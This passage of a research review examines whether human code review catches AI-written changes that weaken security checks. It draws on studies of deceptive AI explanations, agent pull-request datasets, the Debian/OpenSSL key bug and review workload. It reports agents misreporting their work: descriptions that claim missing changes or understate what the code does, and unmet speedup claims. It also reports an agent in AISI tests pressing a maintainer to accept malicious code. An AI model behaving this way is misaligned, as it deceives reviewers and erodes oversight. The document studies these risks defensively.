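In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The feedback was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

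A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than deceptive labels alone did. Both groups saw the same wrong verdict, so the difference between them comes from the explanation.

The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones do, but the evidence for this is weaker. Danry and colleagues measured how much people changed their ratings, and someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much further when an honest explanation agrees with them. This may partly explain the larger shifts after deceptive explanations.

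Deceptive explanations were somewhat less persuasive when they didn't logically support their conclusions, which can happen even when an explanation is true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with logically valid ones, about as much as explanations had added. The description of the invoice change has the same flaw, since the web page may confirm the owner, but the second check could still be needed if something else calls the function. A reader would notice this only by wondering whether anything else does.

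People who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. These self-ratings may measure overconfidence more than knowledge.

In more recent experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. They conclude that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them, though later corrections reversed the misleading model's effect. Current models can probably write more convincing explanations than GPT-3, which is now several generations old, particularly if their training rewards answers that people find convincing.

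### More agreement without better judgement

An explanation of AI advice, like a rationale in code review, could increase agreement either by making people worse at telling good advice from bad (lower sensitivity) or by making them more willing to accept advice of any quality (a shifted criterion). Several experiments point towards a shifted criterion.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode barely changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. The paper concludes that its conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, but not in how well they told good advice from bad.

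*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were, so it is the closest of these studies to the question about fluent rationales. Explanations increased average reliance on the AI's predictions. Making them more persuasive did not change average accuracy, but fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations.

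There is some evidence that explanations do direct harm when the AI is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recorded 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was correct and lowered it when the AI erred. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students*, also found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 students, but correct ones did not significantly raise it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research on people who screened proposals for innovations. Narrative explanations reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly identifies a flawed AI recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found little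 change in such overrides, so the effect evidently doesn't appear in every task.

Even a pure shift in criterion would matter for safeguards, and a team could easily mistake it for an improvement. Suppose fluent descriptions lead the hypothetical reviewer, who flags 50% of weakened changes and 5% of harmless ones, to flag 40% and 3% instead. Sensitivity is almost unchanged. If 100 of 10,000 changes are weakened, the reviewer misses 60 of them rather than 50, but needless objections fall from 495 to 297. Total errors therefore drop from 545 to 357, so overall accuracy improves even though ten more weakened safeguards get through.

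### Explanations that expose a mistake

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer, rather than automatically deferring to an explanation. Many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, and the paper suggests this is because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

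Five studies with 731 people tested the idea. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people shown the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people shown only the suggested exit.

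The form of the explanation mattered a great deal. Another group received the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation and, in the medium and large mazes, more often than people who saw the path highlighted. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero.

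People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This supports the view that checking is partly a choice, and is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which participants have nothing at stake.

The maze explanations always showed the whole path, so a wrong suggestion always came with visible evidence against it. A rationale for a code change usually lacks this advantage. It can be accurate in every detail it gives and still leave out the part that matters. The maze results are therefore better evidence about complete and honest explanations than about the ones reviewers are likely to get.

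### When an explanation helps

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the explanations differed in how easily people could check them. People who saw the headline explanations had a reason to believe something but no evidence on the screen to compare it against. The highlighted paths showed people what to check and made checking much faster. An explanation helps when it points to something the reviewer can verify quickly, but does harm when the reviewer accepts it instead of checking.

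The maze studies also suggest that what the reviewer verifies must look different if the change is bad. A path through a maze wall is visibly wrong, but a true statement about the wrong piece of code remains true even if the change is bad.

Putting the trade-off as a simple rule makes it easier to see how the parts interact. Someone who weighs effort against benefit will carry out a check if:

chance the change is bad × chance the check would reveal it × cost of a miss > cost of the check

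Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the invoice change is bad, and expects to lose 500 minutes later if they miss the problem. Finding every caller of the function would take 40 minutes and would certainly reveal the problem. Without any rationale, the reviewer does the search, because it would save an expected 50 minutes (10% of 500). If a reassuring description lowers the suspected chance to 4%, the expected saving falls to 20 minutes, and the reviewer approves the change without searching. If the same description also reduces the search to two minutes, the reviewer still does it. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers don't calculate like this, but the example shows that the same reassurance can be harmless or harmful depending on whether the description also makes checking faster.

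Some other experiments fit this condition. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with help from an AI. They relied on it too much when it gave written explanations, but less so when the text came with a map highlighting the relevant parts of the image. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations on logic questions from a law school admission test recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. On visual puzzles, recovery was lowest with explanations, though the differences were not statistically significant. A reader can compare an argument about a text with the text itself, but has to match a written explanation of a visual puzzle to the shapes, much like the written directions for the maze.

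Expertise may also help by making explanations easier to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resilient to wrong advice. A physician can compare the explanation with the image from memory and training, as a reviewer in the invoice example could if they already knew about the phone app. General programming experience does not provide that knowledge, which may be one reason it predicted so little in the assertion experiment.

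None of these experiments tested the condition in code review, and it is easy to fit a condition to results that are already known. Vasconcelos and colleagues come closest to a real test because they predicted in advance that highlights would help in hard mazes and that written directions would help less. They also predicted a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one.

### Two rationales for the deleted ownership check

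The invoice change deletes an ownership check, and two different descriptions of it could both be honest. One is "This ownership check is redundant," and the other is "Line 42 of the invoice page compares the same two values before it calls this function."

The first description doesn't point the reviewer to any code. To test it, they would have to work out what is supposed to make the check redundant, find that code, and then look for other routes to the function. With the second, they can open line 42 and read it in less than a minute, though how much this reveals depends on what is wrong.

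| What is true of the application | With "this check is redundant" | With line 42 named |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice page has no ownership check | The reviewer has to find the page's code to learn this | Opening line 42 shows it |
| The page checks only this year's invoices | The reviewer has to find the code and read its conditions | Line 42 and the lines around it show it |
| The phone app calls the function without a check | The reviewer has to search for every caller | Line 42 gives no sign of it |
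| Every caller checks the owner | The reviewer has to search for every caller | Line 42 confirms this only for the page |

Naming the line clearly helps with the first two problems. It also helps reviewers quickly spot a description that does not match the code. An author who has to find the line may notice the mistake before review, which would prevent some accidents.

For the phone app, the more precise description could even make things worse. Without a description, the reviewer in the earlier example would have spent 40 minutes searching. The reference to line 42 lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a problem to 4%. The reviewer opens the line, since that takes almost no time, and finds the check there as described. If that rules out half of the ways the change could be bad, the remaining chance is about 2%, and the 40-minute search now has an expected benefit of only 10 minutes.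 The reviewer therefore skips it and approves the change that exposes the invoices.

It is unclear whether real reviewers stop at that point. An experiment could test this fairly easily by giving the two descriptions to different reviewers and recording which files they open. It would also need harmless versions of the change to show whether a precise reference improves reviewers' judgement or only makes them more likely to approve.

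A description that names every caller would work better for the phone app than either of these, because the reviewer could search for `download_invoice` and compare the results with the list. A missing caller would show up as a mismatch, much like the path through the wall. But the search works only if the reviewer can see all the code that calls the function, and they may not be able to see the phone app's code.

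## What repository records and two cases show

People in an experiment review code because a researcher asks them to, but in a working project a reviewer can approve a change without opening the diff, and sometimes nobody reviews it. Public repositories keep a history of each pull request, so researchers can examine which changes real projects accepted and refused. These histories cover far more changes than any experiment, but the ones that weakened a safeguard are not labeled.

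### The AIDev collection

Most of the recent studies use AIDev, the collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from which Siddiq and colleagues drew their data. According to *Who Said CVE?* (2026), a study of how pull requests mention known vulnerabilities, they come from 116,211 repositories and run up to 1 August 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. AIDev's creators identified them by traces such as account names and co-author fields. A developer who pastes in code from an assistant may leave no such trace, so AIDev misses many such changes.

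Researchers usually work with a subset of AIDev that includes comments and review decisions. It has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Codex wrote 65% of them. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of all the pull requests came from 22 repositories, and one repository contributed 8,913, more than a quarter of the total. The median repository contributed two.

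An average over all 33,596 therefore mostly reflects a few projects that use agents heavily. It also reflects the agents of 2025, whose mistakes may differ from those of current models.

### How many changes a person visibly reviewed

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had reviewed these pull requests. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both. The table gives their counts as shares of all pull requests in each group.

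| Recorded review | Agents, all repositories (33,596) | Agents, shared repositories (9,616) | People, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Across all repositories, people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9% of the agents' pull requests. In repositories that had both agents' and human-written pull requests, the shares were 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. The lower overall figure therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents most, rather than reviewers neglecting AI-written code. However, people were much more likely to review a change without an AI reviewer also commenting if a person had written it.

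Someone may have read the code even when the review is listed as "None". Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) had read it and approved it silently. A developer who starts Codex may also read its code before opening the pull request. Siddiq and colleagues report that half of Codex's pull requests unrelated to security closed within little more than a minute, which suggests that any careful reading happened before they were opened or not at all.

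A comment from a person doesn't prove that they read the code. Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. Another 28% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check.

Reviews by AI agents alone may be less independent than they sound. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. An AI agent started 928 of the conversations about agent-written code, and in 94% of those, the same agent had written the code.

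The 15.9% is therefore not an estimate of r, the share of changes that a person really reads, which could be higher or lower. Still, r strongly affects how many weakened safeguards get through. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, reviewers read 80% of the changes and six of the ten weakened safeguards got through. If they read only 16%, 9.2 would get through. Even perfect reviewers would miss 8.4 of the ten at that rate, because they would never see them.

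### How projects receive security changes

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among the 33,596. Projects merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The security-related pull requests stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for the others, and received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0.

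Siddiq and colleagues take this as evidence of closer scrutiny, but size accounts for much of the difference in merge rates. The security changes touched about twice as many files as the others. When the researchers grouped pull requests by description length, projects merged short and medium ones at almost the same rate whether or not they concerned security. A gap remained only among long ones, where projects merged 53.4% of security pull requests and 60.2% of the rest.

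In the same repositories, projects merged 79.2% of human-written security changes. The difference of almost 18 percentage points fits the distrust that practitioners report in surveys. However, the comparison does not adjust for the size of the changes, and the agents' changes may have been larger or worse.

The median change to security configuration closed in 52 minutes, compared with about ten hours for new security features. Many of the configuration edits were probably simple, and a few stayed open for weeks. But configuration also sets many permissions and secure defaults, so a one-word edit can expose a whole system.

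These figures exclude tidy-ups like the invoice change. Siddiq and colleagues also found that agents often changed authentication code, which controls who can log in, while adding a feature that the agents described as an improvement in functionality. A reviewer who relied on that description might give the change less attention than security work receives.

### Flawed changes that projects merged

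Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the same 33,596 pull requests with a different list of words and used a language model to check the matches. They found 675 security-related pull requests, about half as many as Siddiq and colleagues. Such counts depend heavily on how a study defines "security-related".

Rabbi and colleagues then ran Semgrep, an automatic scanner that looks for insecure patterns, on the code before and after each change. Of the 675 changes, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new alert. Of the 853 alerts, 36% were for text-matching patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow, 13% were for code that could let an attacker run commands on the server, and 10% were for path traversal, the flaw that let a user escape the permitted folder in one of the student programming tasks.

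Rabbi and colleagues report results for each agent separately. Adding them up shows how the scanner's alerts relate to what projects decided.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Projects merged 64% of changes with a new alert and 61% of those without one, counting only changes they had decided on. If reviewers had been good at catching these weaknesses, projects should have merged a smaller share of the changes with alerts. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that reviewers often miss them.

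That goes a little too far. The researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit the flagged code, and some reviewers may have seen the problem and correctly judged it harmless. Only 80 changes with alerts had been accepted or rejected, so the true merge rate for such changes could easily be ten percentage points lower. The result is still discouraging, because these changes were explicitly about security and an automatic tool could find their possible flaws.

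Rejections are equally hard to interpret, and counting them all as detections would credit reviewers with many catches they never made. Rabbi and colleagues sorted the reasons for the 219 rejections into 14 categories. In 38.8% of cases nobody gave a reason, and in 12.3% the pull request had been inactive for too long. Another 10.5% introduced bugs or broke an interface that other code relied on. No category covers security flaws specifically, though some may be among the bugs. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, a 2026 study of a broader sample of 353 rejections, found signs of a technical failure in 35.7%, process reasons (such as duplicates or inactivity) in 31.2%, and too little evidence to classify the remaining 33.1%.

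A merge is also weak evidence that someone checked the claims in the change's description. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which an agent claimed to have made a program faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half of the merged changes altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Speed is relatively easy to measure, so claims of "no change in behaviour" may well be checked even less.

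### Descriptions that misstate the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for pull request descriptions that do not match the code. They automatically scored each description on whether it was long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fit the type of task. Of 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored badly enough to count as clear mismatches.

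Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 changes whose descriptions did not match their code, compared with 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that reviewers notice misleading descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 changes, and projects merged only eight of those 234. Its mismatched descriptions mostly claimed work that the code did not contain, and a reviewer can easily spot an empty or nearly empty diff. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched changes and 82% for the others.

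For safeguards, the more relevant mismatches are descriptions that leave out something the code does. Gong and colleagues read 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests and found that 45.4% claimed changes that were missing and 22.0% understated what the code did. Understatement was the most common problem in refactoring, at 40.5% of mismatches. It was also the main problem for Cursor, where the effect of mismatches on acceptance almost disappears. Projects merged 67.7% of Cursor's mismatched pull requests and 73.3% of the rest, but only 31 were clear mismatches, which may be too few to show a real difference. The result is consistent with the assertion experiment, in which comments that left something out misled programmers while plainly wrong ones had no clear effect.

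The share of descriptions that mislead reviewers is probably higher than 1.7%, because the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that people checked by hand. It would probably also miss the invoice change, since the two-sentence description is long enough for two deleted lines and mentions the right part of the program, and the score does not check whether another caller exists.

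### Longer conversations about AI-written code

Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of code, from 2022 to November 2025. People started 6,519 of these about agent-written code and 116,874 about human-written code. The conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer on average. Those about human-written code averaged only 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment, which suggests little extra scrutiny.

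Some of the extra discussion also had little to do with the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it could not. The reviewer spent much of the exchange finding out what the agent could do.

Requests for clarification made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers often start investigating a deletion by asking a question, as when one asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A similar question about the ownership check could lead the author to look for other callers. Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they don't expect a useful answer, or because the agent's description already gives one.

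Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each conversation led to a related change in the merged code. They report that 47.6% did for human-written code and 17.5% for agent-written code, but the second figure counts changes only from conversations that ended before an agent replied. About a third of the conversations about agent-written code ended that early, and roughly half of those led to a change, similar to the rate for human-written code.

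Their definition can also miss cases where a reviewer protects a safeguard. If a reviewer objects to a deleted check and the project closes the whole pull request, the conversation counts as one without a related change, even if the reviewer stopped a dangerous change.

### The missing count of weakened safeguards

None of these studies measures how often agents remove a check, skip a test or widen a permission in real pull requests, or how often reviewers object to those changes. No such count seems to exist, though a few studies measure something close to parts of it.

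*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares agent-supported and human-written pull requests, describes earlier research on the tests that AI systems add. Those tests contained more assertions than human-written ones and brought similar improvements in coverage, the share of code that tests run. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns new tests and doesn't show how often agents delete or loosen existing ones.

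Existing tests would often miss a weakened safeguard. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 changes by agents in Java and Python. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. When such a change passes CI, the existing tests have shown only that the rest of the program still works.

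*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) compares the number of vulnerabilities in a project before and after what it calls silent pull requests by AI agents. The number stayed the same for 98.53% of them, and their effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted them. However, the number would also stay the same if a pull request fixed one vulnerability and introduced another, or if it removed a backup check whose absence does no harm until another check fails.

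Weakened permissions are harder still to identify from repository records. On GitHub, workflow files define what CI runs and can set what its jobs are allowed to do. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million versions of these files from over 49,000 repositories. Every week, 7.3% of the files changed, usually in a single place. The study found no conclusive sign that AI coding tools had affected how often the files changed. However, its categories describe which part of a file changed, not whether an edit to a permission widened or narrowed it.

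Researchers could roughly count weakened safeguards in existing data by searching diffs for deleted permission checks, new skip markers and broader access settings. An expert would then have to judge each match, because many of the deletions would be justified. The count would still miss any weakening that the search terms did not cover.

### What reviewers missed before coding agents

Records of human-written changes provide a baseline. They show that reviewers missed security flaws long before AI agents wrote much code. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. They compared 516 reviews in which someone identified a security defect with 374 in which everyone missed one.

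The researchers collected the two groups separately to compare them, so the group sizes depend on how they searched. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered. Dividing 516 by the total of 890, which gives 58%, therefore doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers caught.

In the comparison, reviewers missed more defects when a change affected many directories, and they identified more when the review took longer or the change was a bug fix. Developers who had carried out many reviews were more likely to miss a defect, possibly because they were overloaded or received harder changes. Either way, the finding is another reason not to assume that an experienced reviewer will catch a weakened safeguard.

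Developers also don't always fix the problems that reviewers notice. In *Toward effective secure code reviews* (2024), Charoenwet and colleagues examined 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. When reviewers raised a security concern, developers tried to address it in 39% to 41% of cases, depending on the project. They only acknowledged it in 30% to 36% of cases, and left it unfixed in another 18% to 20% because people disagreed about the solution.

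Some of those concerns were surely mistaken or trivial, so the fix rate for serious flaws may be higher. But if half of reviewers flagged a weakened safeguard and 40% of their concerns led to a fix, h would be only 0.2.

### Weakenings that leave no record

The most important gap in all these records is the weakened changes that nobody has discovered. Suppose reviewers receive 100 weakened changes, block 40 and merge 60, and people discover ten of the merged ones over the following years. A researcher would then know of 50 weakened changes, 40 of them blocked, and might report that reviewers caught 80% when they caught 40%. The error is larger for subtler weakenings because people are less likely to find them later.

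The human comparison groups may also include AI-written changes. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests that AIDev listed as human-written, after finding that automated accounts or AI agents had created them. Changes that people wrote with an assistant without leaving a trace presumably remain, which would make AI-written and human-written changes look more alike than they are.

Company reviewers may catch more or fewer weakened safeguards than reviewers in public projects. A company can require an approving review for every change, and its reviewers may know about a phone app that an outside volunteer has never heard of. But they may also be under pressure to approve a colleague's work quickly. In a public project, anyone can inspect the code after the merge, so a missed weakening has more chances to be found, but many projects have only one or two people with the time to look.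 The GitHub records therefore can't show how often reviewers at a bank or a hospital catch weakened safeguards.

### Two lines that Debian removed

Individual cases can show what statistics leave out, such as why a person thought a change was safe. One of the best-known cases of a weakened safeguard occurred in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system that distributes its own package of OpenSSL. OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a pool to produce random numbers, which it uses to create secret keys. An attacker who can guess the numbers can reproduce the keys.

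In 2006, a tool that looks for memory errors was producing warnings about OpenSSL. The Debian developer responsible for the package traced them to two lines of code and removed both. Russ Cox, a programmer who explained the episode in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), showed that the lines were in different functions and did different jobs, although both read:

```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
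```

One of them added whatever was in an unused piece of memory, and OpenSSL could work without it. The other added nearly all of the unpredictable data. Once both were gone, only the process ID, the number that Linux assigns to a running program, still varied. It had about 32,000 possible values, so an attacker could generate every likely key of a given type in advance.

The developer had asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove the lines, and had mentioned that the pool might receive less randomness. An OpenSSL developer replied that he favoured removing them if that helped with debugging. The developer who made the change had identified the right risk and consulted people who knew the code, but nobody worked out how much randomness would be lost.

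The faulty package entered Debian's development version in September 2006. Debian published a warning in May 2008, about 20 months later, after one of its developers, Luciano Bello, discovered that the keys were predictable. Programs worked normally in the meantime because a predictable key can encrypt data just as a random one can, so an ordinary test would have passed before and after the change.

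The case resembles the invoice example. The reason given for the change was true, since removing the lines did stop the warnings, but it was irrelevant to whether the second line was needed. The two lines also looked like duplicates, and anyone who checked only the harmless one would have felt reassured.

The Debian case shows that an honest, well-explained change can destroy an important safeguard in public code and survive for many months. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because people remember the case for its severity, and similar mistakes that someone caught within a day didn't become well known. The case also doesn't measure how reviewers respond to AI-written changes, since no AI system was involved and the mailing-list exchange was less formal than a pull request review.

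### A maintainer who rejected an agent's code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has described a more recent case with a different outcome. During its July 2026 test runs, an agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. By AISI's account, the maintainer rejected it.

This case shows that an agent that argues for its code does not always wear a reviewer down. It also involves deliberate harm, which is rare in the repository studies, where most of the flaws are probably accidents. But we can't tell from the outcome alone what made the difference. The maintainer may have recognized the danger in the code, distrusted a stranger who kept insisting, or not wanted the feature. Only recognizing the danger would help much against a quiet two-line deletion from an agent that the team already uses every day.

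The two cases also don't imply a success rate of one in two. Debian's mistake drew attention because it went undetected for so long, while the AISI case came to light because evaluators were examining the agent's actions. To estimate how often maintainers refuse malicious code, evaluators would need to report every attempt of the same kind, including any that maintainers accepted.

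## Whether detection keeps pace with more code and more capable models

The maintainer who rejected malicious code in July 2026 was dealing with one persistent agent. Many company reviewers instead face a steady stream of AI-written changes, from models that developers replace every few months. Whether reviewers keep up depends on how each term in the formula for missed weakenings changes over time:

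M = V × w × (1 − r × h)

V is the number of changes, w is the share that weaken a safeguard, r is the share that people actually read, and h is the chance that a reader blocks a change that weakens a safeguard.

"Keeping pace" can mean blocking the same share of weakened changes as before, or letting through no more of them than before. The second is harder, because a team that doubles its output and reviews every change as well as it used to will still merge twice as many weakened safeguards.

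### When output doubles but reading time does not

In the running example, reviewers read 800 of 1,000 changes, and six of the ten weakened safeguards get through. Suppose the team now submits 2,000 changes but its reviewers still have time for only 800, which lowers r to 0.4. Reviewers see eight of the 20 weakened safeguards and block four, as before, so 16 get through.

More careful reading alone can't bring the number back to six, because 12 weakened changes would still get through unread even if reviewers blocked every one they read. With r at 0.4 and h at 0.5, w would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.4% to reach six.

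Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how much the total amount of code has grown. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

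### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to code review. The data come from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

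The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

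The table shows how human review changed. There were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, and the last two columns multiply the shares by those totals. The counts are approximate because the paper's figures are rounded.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Per 100 before | Per 310 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
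| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The value of r depends on whether an approval without a comment counts as reading. If it does, r fell from 0.89 to 0.68. If only reviews with comments count, r fell from 0.39 to 0.21. With w at 1% and h at 0.5, missed weakenings per 1,000 original changes would rise from about 6 to 20 under the first definition and from about 8 to 28 under the second. Under both definitions, they would grow roughly three and a half times, mostly because there are so many more changes.

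Reviewers do not seem to have been less careful with AI-written code than with other code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the order to double output, pull requests with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. This fits the label experiments, which found little sign that reviewers trust AI more than people. A heavier workload is a better explanation for the decline than leniency toward AI-written code.

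The company handled the extra work without reviewing faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first comment to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because a smaller share of changes received a commented review. The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%, but coverage doesn't measure how many weakened safeguards they catch.

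### What steady merge and revert rates leave open

Despite this, the usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Worse code and weaker review together could produce the same rates, so they don't show that the lighter review did no harm.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 changes are flawed and reviewers reject 10 of them. The merge rate is 90%, and 5 flawed changes get through. Later, 20 of every 100 are flawed, but hurried reviewers still reject only 10. The merge rate is still 90%, but 10 flawed changes get through. A team that looked only at the merge rate would not see that the number of flawed changes getting through had doubled.

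Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but someone has to notice a problem first. Customers will complain within hours if a change breaks the invoice download button, but if it deletes the ownership check, the button still works for everyone, and there may be no reason to revert the change until someone downloads a stranger's invoice. Debian's predictable keys went unnoticed for about 20 months because they, too, still worked.

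The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week or two, these developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they were apparently doing more work overall rather than cleaning up mistakes. From this, He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they say they cannot rule out costs that their measures miss. That seems right for ordinary bugs, but the flat rates are almost no evidence about weakened safeguards.

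Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Technology leaders in the survey rated AI-written code above their own staff's code at review, yet reported more production incidents over the past year. Most said their teams often ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. About three in ten organisations had been affected by newly introduced security vulnerabilities in the previous six months. The survey relies on managers' impressions, and New Relic benefits if people believe that review misses problems.

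### Less comment on each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues compared merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026, in open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use in both periods. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

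However, among pull requests that a person had reviewed, comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-written changes and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Spreading the same number of comments over that much more code would have lowered the rate to about 35%. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but they roughly match what one would expect if reviewers' time had barely grown.

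Fewer comments per line may not mean less attention. AI-written code may be wordier, or tidy enough to need fewer remarks about style, and an automated reviewer may have already raised the obvious points. The paper also argues for audits that test whether developers understand their AI-written code, and a decline in attention would support that case. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's account, but a reviewer who works that way would not see a deleted check.

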